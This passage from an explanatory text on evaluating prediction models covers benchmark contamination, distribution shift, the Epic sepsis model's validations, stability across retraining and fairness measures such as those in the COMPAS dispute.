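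Recht and colleagues attribute this drop to small differences in difficulty between the old and new images, which remained despite their efforts to avoid them. Roth reads it as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the scores. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, gains on the old test should have carried over only in part, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on the old images went with slightly more than one point on the new ones. When Recht and colleagues kept only the new images that workers had approved most readily, the models scored about as well as on the originals. Their explanation seems better, and it makes ImageNet mainly an example of distribution shift, in which the old figures overstated accuracy on the new images by more than ten points.

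### Test questions in training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers from public tests. This is the duplicate problem again, except that the training text is too large for anyone to read, and outsiders usually can't search it.

One way to check for memorized test data is to ask a model for something it could hardly work out. SWE-bench tests models on fixing real bugs in open-source software. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the description of a bug, without the code, and asked which file needed fixing. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in the benchmark and up to 53% of the time for other projects. General familiarity with famous projects may explain some of that difference, but it is hard to explain all of it without memorization. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores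 on the most widely used version of the test, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the reference fixes.

Another method is to compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training. The *MathArena* project did this in 2025 with mathematics competitions and found strong signs that models had been trained on one competition's 2024 problems. New questions avoid this problem until they enter the training data of later models, but they may not resemble what people will ask.

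### Inputs, base rates and relations

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. Three things can differ between test and use:

- The inputs. P(x) changes, while the chance of illness for a given set of readings, P(y | x), stays the same. The hospital opens a ward for the elderly and sees many more 85-year-olds.
- The base rate. P(y) changes, while ill patients and healthy patients each look as they did before, so P(x | y) is the same. A flu season doubles the number of ill patients.
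- The relation. P(y | x) itself changes. Doctors start giving antibiotics to everyone with a fever and a fast pulse, and the same readings now lead to fewer illnesses.

A medical trial with language models shows how changed inputs can lower accuracy. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed it step by step in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when doctors wrote up each case in a single, complete prompt, 83% with patients' own wording, and 64% in a conversation of several turns. When real people used the models and reached their own conclusions, they were right 34% of the time. Raman and colleagues attribute this last drop of 30 points to what people do with the answers, which no set of test questions can measure. They warn that how they split the earlier drop between wording and conversation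 depends on which change they make first.

A change in the base rate has a predictable effect. If only the base rate changes, the correct odds for each patient are

new odds = stated odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models on patients from a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease, and tested them on 97 patients in Boston, 23.7% of whom had it. By the formula that corrects for this difference in prevalence, a stated risk of 65% should mean about 26% in Boston. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the patients' ranking or the AUC.

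The AUC of all five models fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, about what guessing would give. The base rate can't explain this drop. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical Indian values. The Boston diagnoses came from a formula based on a blood test, which may not match how the Indian hospital defined the disease. With only 23 ill patients in Boston, this was a stress test, as Eniolade says, and not a proper external validation. It still illustrates how the three kinds of change occur together.

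A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is the hardest to notice in advance, because it can be detected only in cases with known outcomes. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUC was 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries outside the setting where it was developed. Refitting the model to local data raised the AUC to 0.75, which suggests that the inputs were still informative but the old weights were wrong for the new setting.

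### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of all US patients, released a model that calculates a new sepsis score for hospital patients every 15 minutes. Epic had built and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

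Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, their counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

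The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert on 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight was correct.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Epic said the researchers had skipped the local tuning that hospitals are supposed to do, and had set a low threshold that suits a rapid-response team but not ward doctors and nurses. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold objection is weak because AUC covers every threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but raised the number of missed cases above 1,709. The 183 patients are a better argument, since they are the ones for whom an alert could have made a difference, though the model issued about 38 alerts for each of them.

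The fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 reflects a change in how sepsis was defined and timed as well as the move to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

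In a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients, the model did well mainly once doctors had begun to act. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood.

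### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, although more than a hundred organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model locally. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version was better at every site. Its AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But false alarms remained common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of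 sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The AUC also depends on the analyst's choices. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at a Massachusetts health system without showing its scores to anyone. On the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they applied. The mix of patients mattered even more. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted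 to hospital, the AUC was only 0.75 under the definition that gave 0.89 for all encounters.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area to test the version of the sepsis model that had not been retrained locally. They first took one score per stay, as most studies do: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. That gave an AUC of 0.86. They then checked, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears. This gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they also silenced the model for eight hours after every alert, as many hospitals do to spare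 their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

The one-score method makes the model look more accurate than it is. It uses the time sepsis began to select the score, ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later fell ill, and doesn't correct for healthy patients leaving sooner, which gives them less time to set off an alert. But 0.62 is not the model's true AUC either. The four-system study also evaluated individual scores and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Part of the difference may come from local retraining, and part may come from how Tuttle and colleagues calculated their AUC. They computed one for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which excludes any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being most common soon after arrival.

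### Reading the doctors

A blood culture order is in the record when the model computes its score, so using it is not leakage, but it does reveal that a doctor is already worried. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, September 2026) argues that many clinical models may get much of their performance from such traces of judgment, such as unplanned tests, consultations and more frequent pulse checks than usual. Training rewards only good predictions, so it does not distinguish signs of illness from signs that a clinician suspects it.

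Their most striking evidence is a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations. Models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. Their other main case is the first Epic model, which had an AUC of 0.62 when the researchers counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded scores that followed the first evidence of a treatment plan.

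Checks for leakage can't show whether the model relies on the shortcut, because all the timestamps are in order. A test at another hospital can't show it either, because doctors there also order cultures when they are worried, so the shortcut still works. Yang and colleagues want developers to state at what point in a patient's care the model is meant to help, and to test it with the information available at that point. For an early-warning model, this means counting only scores from before a recorded sign that doctors suspected a problem, and repeating the analysis with several different signs as the cutoff.

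The proposal has limits, most of which they acknowledge. A doctor may be worried for hours before ordering anything. Excluding the later scores also changes which patients and moments remain, so the fall in AUC doesn't measure how much the model relied on doctors. And the objection applies only to claims of early warning, since a model meant to forecast how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow can sensibly learn from doctors' suspicions.

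Even there, it applies to some models more than others. The revised Epic model lost only about two points in the four-system study. In Massachusetts, excluding scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under the definition Epic used to train the model, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate test, another common step when sepsis is suspected, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. None of these cut-offs fixes a further problem with the label. That definition requires that someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is labelled as not having it, and the model is scored as correct if it gives no alert.

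### What another hospital adds

External validation means testing a finished model on data from another place, period or institution. It catches errors that tests on data from the original source cannot. A model that relied on locker numbers would fail at a second hospital, as would one fitted to the quirks of a single test set. External validation can also distinguish models that score alike on the original data but differ elsewhere, a problem called underspecification. The people who carry it out usually have less reason than the developers to hope for a good result.

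Test results from some hospitals can't establish how well a model will work at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model's performance varied across nine hospitals in one network and was worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The revised model was also weaker at the two sites that were large referral centres with sicker patients.

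The four AUCs for the revised model allow a rough calculation. They were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, with an average of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.046. Each is precise to about one point, thanks to the tens of thousands of encounters behind it. For a fifth health system, however, the sample consists of four systems. If systems are random draws from a bell curve, the 95% range for the next one is

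0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4),

where 3.18 replaces the usual 1.96 because four values give only a vague idea of the spread. The range runs from 0.71 to beyond the maximum of 1. Testing at more hospitals would narrow it, but if the spread stayed the same, even a thousand would leave about nine points on either side, because the hospitals really do differ.

The alert threshold transfers even less well between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases, and it could not have predicted this from Emory's excellent results. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore advise each health system to test the model on its own patients before using it.

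## Stability across retraining, resampling and time

Each of the four health systems that tested the revised Epic model had first retrained it on local patients, and hospitals will retrain such models again as their patients change. Every retraining produces a new model, which may treat some patients differently even if its test score is the same as before. People who call a model "stable" may mean any of three things, which call for different tests:

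- Rerun stability. The same training procedure gives similar predictions when developers run it again, with a fresh sample of patients or a different random seed. (The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters.)
- Algorithmic stability. Removing one case from the training data barely changes the predictions.
- Score stability over time. The model stays fixed, and its scores this year are spread out much as they were last year.

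How one fixed model responds when an input changes is a matter for the sensitivity checks.

### Equally accurate, different patients

Suppose the hospital trains its model twice with different seeds, and both versions are right about 92% of the 10,000 test patients. With only two possible answers, the versions disagree about a patient exactly when one is right and the other wrong. So

disagreement = error of A + error of B − 2 × share that both get wrong.

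If each version is wrong on 8% of patients, the two disagree on none when they fail on the same patients and on 16% when their errors never overlap. In the second case, 1,600 patients would get a flag from only one version. The two versions could even have identical tables of hits and misses. If each finds 350 of the 500 ill patients, they may have as few as 200 in common. In that case, a random number determines whether a nurse checks on the other 300, and the hospital can't use the test results to decide which version is better.

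The disagreement is usually smaller than the maximum. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, cite a theoretical result that two training runs of a network disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided the runs' pooled probabilities are well calibrated. For the hospital, the two versions would disagree about 800 patients and share half their errors. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of scores that predict reoffending, also finds that the worst case can mislead, because many equally good models may exist and still agree about nearly everyone.

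To test how much the random seed matters in medical imaging, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, in sets of 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which at least one copy disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Two copies picked at random would disagree less often, because this measure counts an image even if only one of the 50 copies gives a differing prediction. The ultrasound dataset was also small, with 546 training images and 156 test images.

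The test sets may have been too small to show whether the copies were equally good. Accuracy on the ultrasound images differed by up to 16 percentage points between copies of one network, but the researchers treated them as equally good because their confidence intervals overlapped, a criterion they acknowledge can miss real differences. A more sensitive image-by-image comparison distinguished the best copy of one network for abdominal scans from 88% of the others, although choosing the best copy after seeing the scores exaggerates its lead. Some copies were therefore probably worse than others, but a hospital that trains a single network won't know whether it has a better or worse copy, or which of its patients another copy would have diagnosed differently.

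Researchers call a collection of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier work found that such models disagree most near the decision threshold, and disproportionately about people from minority groups. Scholars dispute whether this wrongs anyone. The philosophers Creel and Hellman hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless some other right is at stake. Lockfisch and colleagues reply that in medicine such a right is at stake, because patients are entitled to consistent, evidence-based treatment.

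*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if equally accurate models conflict strongly about a person, they cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, whatever their overall accuracy. Their disagreement can therefore be used to identify unreliable individual predictions. This seems right when the predicted risks are far apart. But if one model puts a patient's risk at 9.9% and another at 10.1%, a 10% threshold produces opposite flags even though the estimates are nearly the same, so it is worth comparing the risks as well as the flags.

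### Ten runs on the same patients

Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues made that comparison in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022), using the records of about 1.6 million Stanford patients. On the first of each month, their models predicted who would have an emergency admission within 30 days, with separate models for diabetes, heart failure and chronic lung disease admissions. For each task, they trained a small neural network ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and did the same with logistic regression.

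Overall performance, including AUC, hardly changed from run to run. To see what happened to individual patients, the researchers used two other measures. The Jaccard index compares lists of the patients at highest risk, such as the 100 whom a care manager has time to phone:

J = patients on both lists / patients on at least one list.

Two lists of 100 with 80 names in common contain 120 distinct names, so their Jaccard index (J) is 80/120, or 0.67. On all four tasks, the networks' lists overlapped less than those from logistic regression. The shortest lists overlapped least, so the lists are least stable when staff can help only a few patients.

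Kendall's τ compares whole rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages over all pairs of runs:

| Task | τ, neural network | τ, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency admission | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Heart failure | 0.88 | 0.99 |
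| Diabetes | 0.59 | 0.91 |

With a τ of 0.59, two runs of the diabetes network ranked about one pair of patients in five in opposite orders. The data used to build it contained only 701 diabetes admissions among five million monthly predictions, so much of the ranking was probably due to chance. A version of τ that gives more weight to the top ranks was 0.83, which indicates that much of the disagreement was among low-risk patients.

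Averaging the outputs of ten networks improved stability. For emergency admissions, the τ between two such averages was 0.98, higher than for logistic regression, and AUC stayed at 0.91. Averaging requires ten times the training and storage. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues set no acceptable level of instability, because it depends on how many patients the staff can help and how often the hospital retrains the model.

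### Underspecification

All ten runs used the same data, but a hospital that retrains a model will usually have data from new patients too. Turney's *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* defines stability as the expected agreement between models trained on two batches of data from the same source. Turney had built decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, to help factory engineers find the causes of poor production. The engineers lost confidence when each batch of data produced a radically different tree, even if the trees predicted well.

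Turney measures agreement on artificial cases that cover all combinations of inputs evenly. If two sensors nearly always rise and fall together, successive trees may rely on different sensors, much as retraining can shift weight between two similar blood tests. The trees' predictions differ only when the two readings diverge, such as when one sensor is faulty.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same weakness in large modern models: one training procedure can return many versions that only a change of conditions tells apart. One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

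β − 1/D,

where β is the number of people whom each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, then β = 0.45 with D = 4 fits the early counts as well as β = 0.30 with D = 10. But the first pair implies that about 12% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second pair implies 30%. Which pair the computer returns depends on where it starts its search.

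This differs from the problem with blood cultures, where a model scores better by picking up doctors' suspicions. In that situation every well-trained model has the same fault, because the training data reward it. With underspecification, a sound model may be among those that score equally well, but training has no means of choosing it. Identical training runs will then differ from one another under stress, and D'Amour and colleagues look for that difference as follows:

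1. Train a model several times, changing only the seed or a similarly arbitrary choice.
2. Confirm that all the versions score nearly the same on ordinary test data.
3. Run them on a stress test, meaning data altered in a way that matters for the intended use.
4. Check whether the scores spread out more than on the ordinary test, whether the ordinary scores predict the new ones, and whether the differences are too large or too regular to be noise.

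They tried this on 50 copies of a standard network for recognising photographs in ImageNet. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones.

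Their medical test used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, with data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network types, and the scores on unaltered data were close together. They then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread out, although a model that had learned about kidneys and ignored the ward's routine should hardly have reacted. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many of their warnings, mostly for different patients or at different times. The researchers concede that the alterations were not purely administrative, since kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests carry some medical information.

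Sampling noise could explain some of the differences between runs, as Lockfisch and colleagues point out about such comparisons in general, but it can't explain the pixelation result. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so the random choice of images would produce a spread of only about 0.2 points. The evidence from another experiment, on photographs of skin conditions, is much weaker. The researchers checked four skin types for unusual variation between copies of the model and found it in one, with a p-value of 0.03. Four independent checks would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance.

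How much the copies differ also depends on the stress test. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the 50 copies averaged 26% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. All of them did badly, so the seed mattered much less than the distribution shift. The seed still affected predictions for individual images, since two copies gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

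Later work, including the Stanford and medical-imaging studies, has examined these individual disagreements more closely. D'Amour and colleagues think their experiments understate the problem, because they changed little besides the seed, while real projects involve many other arbitrary choices. They suggest adding requirements that rule out the bad models, which need not reduce accuracy where underspecification is the cause. In a preliminary trial, a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on ordinary data as the original. However, a stress-test result applies only to the model tested, so a hospital that retrains has to run the test again.

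### Two thermometers

Scientists increasingly use trained models as instruments, for example to infer temperature from other sensors. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that the usual checks are not enough for this purpose because they examine one model at a time. These checks cover accuracy on new data, calibration and robustness (output that barely moves when the input changes slightly). Two models can pass all three and still give different values for the same observation. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all models that a training process could legitimately have produced give about the same value for the same observation, wherever the quantity itself keeps its meaning.

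In January 2026 Žliobaitė gave the example of two simple models that infer air temperature from overlapping sets of chemical sensors. Both were trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Their errors, calibration and response to added noise were similar. But the difference between their predictions changed systematically with the true temperature, so a scientist comparing warm days with cold ones would get a different answer from each model.

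Žliobaitė calls measurement stability "orthogonal" to the usual criteria, which goes too far. If each thermometer is typically off by 2 degrees (as a root mean square), the typical gap between them cannot exceed 4 degrees, for the same reason that two models with 8% errors cannot disagree on more than 16% of cases. Models that are accurate enough must therefore largely agree, at least on data like the test data. The example also shows only that the problem can occur, since Žliobaitė chose the two sets of sensors to demonstrate it. Still, models with the accuracy often reached in practice can disagree substantially and systematically, and nobody can detect this by examining only one model.

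Žliobaitė does not object to using such models for prediction, ranking or decision support. The problem would arise if the hospital treated the risk score as a measurement. For example, it might retrain the model and then conclude from a higher average score that this year's patients are sicker.

### Score distributions over time

A hospital that keeps the model fixed can compare scores across years without that confusion. A common tool for this, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bands and notes the share of people in each band in a reference period (eᵢ) and now (aᵢ). Then

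PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

The two factors always have the same sign, so every change adds to the total. Suppose the shares in three risk bands move from 50, 30 and 20% to 40, 30 and 30%:

| Band | Last year (e) | This year (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

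The PSI is about 0.063. Analysts customarily start to worry at 0.1, so they would not flag this change. But the high-risk band has grown by half, which gives the nurses 1,000 more people to watch for every 10,000 patients.

The fixed alarm level also does not adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (k − 1) × (1/N + 1/M), where k is the number of bands and N and M are the numbers of people in the two periods. For three bands and 10,000 patients a year, that is 0.0004, so a PSI of 0.063 reflects a real change. For a clinic with ten bands and 100 patients in each period, it is 0.18, and the alarm would go off most of the time even if nothing had changed.

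A more serious limitation is that the formula contains no outcomes. Suppose that a new infection strikes mainly young patients, whom the model rates as low-risk, while a new treatment protects the old:

| Band | Patients, both years | Fell ill last year | Fell ill this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 400 (8%) |
| Medium | 3,000 | 150 (5%) | 90 (3%) |
| High | 2,000 | 250 (12.5%) | 10 (0.5%) |

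The share of patients in each band is the same in both years, so the PSI is exactly zero. Even the total number of ill patients is unchanged, at 500. But the relation between score and illness has reversed, and the AUC, computed from the bands, has dropped from 0.71 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Only the outcomes reveal this, and they arrive after the scores. (Alarms for a model in daily use therefore need both.)

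### Leaving out one patient

Algorithmic stability has a formal definition, which Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, state as follows. Train one model, fₙ, on n random cases, and another, fₙ₋₁, on the same cases with one left out, using the same seed. Apply both to a new case X. The procedure is (ε, δ)-stable if

P( |fₙ(X) − fₙ₋₁(X)| > ε ) ≤ δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, leaving out one patient has at most a 10% chance of changing a new patient's predicted risk by more than five percentage points.

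Statisticians care about stability because it lets them prove limits on a model's errors without holding out data, so they can train on every case they have. They have proved that some simple methods are stable, such as predicting from the most similar past cases. Complex methods are too hard to analyse, so statisticians can only test their stability by running them and comparing the outputs.

Kim and Barber prove that such testing has severe limits. Their conditions are much the same as in Luo and Barber's theorem on certifying a procedure's average error: independent cases, a black-box procedure, infinitely many possible inputs or outcomes, and a test that is valid in every situation. Here α limits the chance of passing an unstable procedure, and the order of the training cases must not matter. Then a stable procedure passes with probability at most

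α × [ (1 − δ*) / (1 − δ) ]^(N/n),

where N is the number of cases available and δ* is the true probability of a change larger than ε.

If α = 5% and δ = 10%, a perfectly stable procedure (δ* = 0) passes at most 5.6% of the time when the hospital has only as many cases as it trains on. That is barely above the 5% limit for an unstable procedure. An 80% chance of passing requires more than 26 times as many cases as one training run uses, or more than 260,000 patients for a model trained on 10,000.

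The proof compares any stable procedure with a nearly identical one that behaves erratically whenever a particular rare value appears in its training data. If the tester never tries that value, the two procedures look identical, so a test strict enough to reject the unstable one will usually reject the stable one too. Clever resampling doesn't help. When N equals n, the best possible test trains just two models, one with and one without a single case, and compares them on one new patient.

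*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that when data are limited, a tester can establish stability essentially only by trying every possible value, which is rarely feasible. Recorded data take finitely many values in practice, so the search is possible in principle, but thirty yes-or-no inputs already have about 1.07 billion combinations. A thousand training runs on 10,000 patients each would cover less than 1% of them, and the hospital's limit would stay at about 5.6%. Limited computing power is a separate obstacle, since the tester needs many training runs even when data are plentiful.

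These theorems show that a tester who knows nothing about a training procedure cannot guarantee its stability on future data sets. The hospital can still check its own data by leaving out each of its 10,000 training patients in turn, or trying a hundred seeds, and counting how many predictions change, though the result will hold only for those 10,000 patients. Luo and Barber suggest looking for tests of such weaker kinds of stability, or tests for procedures whose workings are partly known. Developers can also make a model more stable by averaging models trained on many random subsets of the data, though this uses the data less efficiently.

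### Stable and wrong

The program that labels every patient "healthy" is perfectly stable in all three senses, but it misses all 500 ill patients. Its answers are the same after every rerun, and leaving out a training case doesn't change them. Its scores always stay in the same band, so the PSI is always zero. Turney notes that a constant output maximises stability, and that restricting the rules a procedure can learn makes it more stable even if the restriction excludes the correct rule.

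Real models can have the same fault on a smaller scale, where it is harder to spot. Lockfisch and colleagues tried a rule under which a group of networks makes a diagnosis only if all of them agree, and otherwise refers the image to a doctor. The groups' diagnoses were correct more often than those of single networks. But on some chest X-rays every network made the same mistake, so the rule would not refer those images to a doctor.

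## Bias checks and differences between groups

If every retrained version of a model misses the same patients, it matters who those patients are. The hospital's model missed 150 of the 500 people who fell ill, but its table of hits and misses doesn't show whether those 150 came from every part of the population or were, for example, mostly women or mostly over 80. A bias check divides the test cases by group and compares the model's results across groups.

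### Statistical bias and group bias

Statistical bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, want the field to return to this older meaning of bias as systematic error, which a larger sample does not reduce. They don't count a real, well-measured difference between populations as bias, even if it may be unfair.

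A model can have no statistical bias overall and still treat groups differently. Suppose it underestimates older patients' risk by five percentage points and overestimates younger patients' risk by the same amount, and the two groups are the same size. The errors cancel on average, but nurses who use the predictions to decide whom to see first will reach the older patients late. Developers can measure these differences in several ways, each based on a different idea of fair treatment.

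### What the measures compare

The simplest measure compares groups' selection rates and doesn't use outcomes. A selection rate is the share of a group that a model flags, shortlists or approves. The measure rests on the moral claim that benefits and burdens should fall on groups in proportion to their numbers, regardless of recorded individual merit, perhaps because past discrimination shaped the records. Under a loose version called the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the employer just passes.

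The regulators themselves call this "merely a rule of thumb", and the result depends on whether the analyst counts selections or rejections. An employer that advances 98% of men and 90% of women easily passes with a ratio of 0.92, but it rejects women at five times the rate of men. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and university admissions, where the law may require proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predictions of crime. They are also hard to justify on a hospital ward. If older patients fall ill more often, nurses need to know this, and a model that flags old and young patients at the same rate doesn't show it.

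Equal error rates are a different standard, which compares people who had the same outcome. A model meets it if it wrongly flags the same share of each group among patients who stayed well, and misses the same share of each group among those who fell ill. The standard rests on the view that two people with the same outcome should have run the same risk of a mistake. Hardt, Price and Srebro gave the idea its usual names, "equalized odds" and "equal opportunity", and the news organisation ProPublica relied on it in the COMPAS dispute described below.

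Bias checks can also compare people who received the same prediction. Predictive parity requires precision to be the same in each group, so that a flag is equally likely to be right whoever receives it. Calibration within groups requires people with the same score to have the outcome at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. Under both criteria, a prediction should mean the same thing in every group, so that a judge or doctor who sees it has no reason to ask which group the person belongs to. Psychologists who design educational tests have long used calibration as their standard of fairness. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity. If most flagged patients in one group have a risk of 80% and most in the other have a risk of 30%, the stated risks can all be correct while precision differs greatly.

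### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that predictive parity and equal error rates are incompatible when the groups have different base rates. The proof takes a few lines. Let a group have N members, a share p of whom fall ill. The model finds

true positives = recall × p × N.

By the definition of precision, each true positive comes with (1 − precision) / precision false ones:

false positives = recall × p × N × (1 − precision) / precision.

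Dividing by the number of healthy people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall but different values of p, their false-positive rates have to differ. The only exceptions are a model that never raises a false alarm and one that never finds anybody. Here are two groups of 3,000 people, with precision of 60% and recall of 70% in both:

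| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fell ill | 1,500 (50%) | 600 (20%) |
| Ill and flagged | 1,050 | 420 |
| Healthy and flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Precision | 1,050 / 1,750 = 60% | 420 / 700 = 60% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 700 / 1,500 = 47% | 280 / 2,400 = 12% |

A healthy member of group A is four times as likely to get a false positive as a healthy member of group B. The model flags 58% of group A and 23% of group B. If group A's false-positive rate were lowered to group B's while precision stayed at 60%, the model would find only 17.5% of group A's ill members instead of 70%.

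Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result at about the same time. Except in special cases, if a score is calibrated, the two groups' average scores will differ among people who fall ill, among people who don't, or among both.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Counting scores above 4 as high risk, it found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high score, and that Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

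Northpointe replied that a high score was right about equally often for both groups. Flores and other academic critics argued that calibration was the proper test and showed that COMPAS met it. Some critics also thought 4 was too low a threshold and preferred 7.

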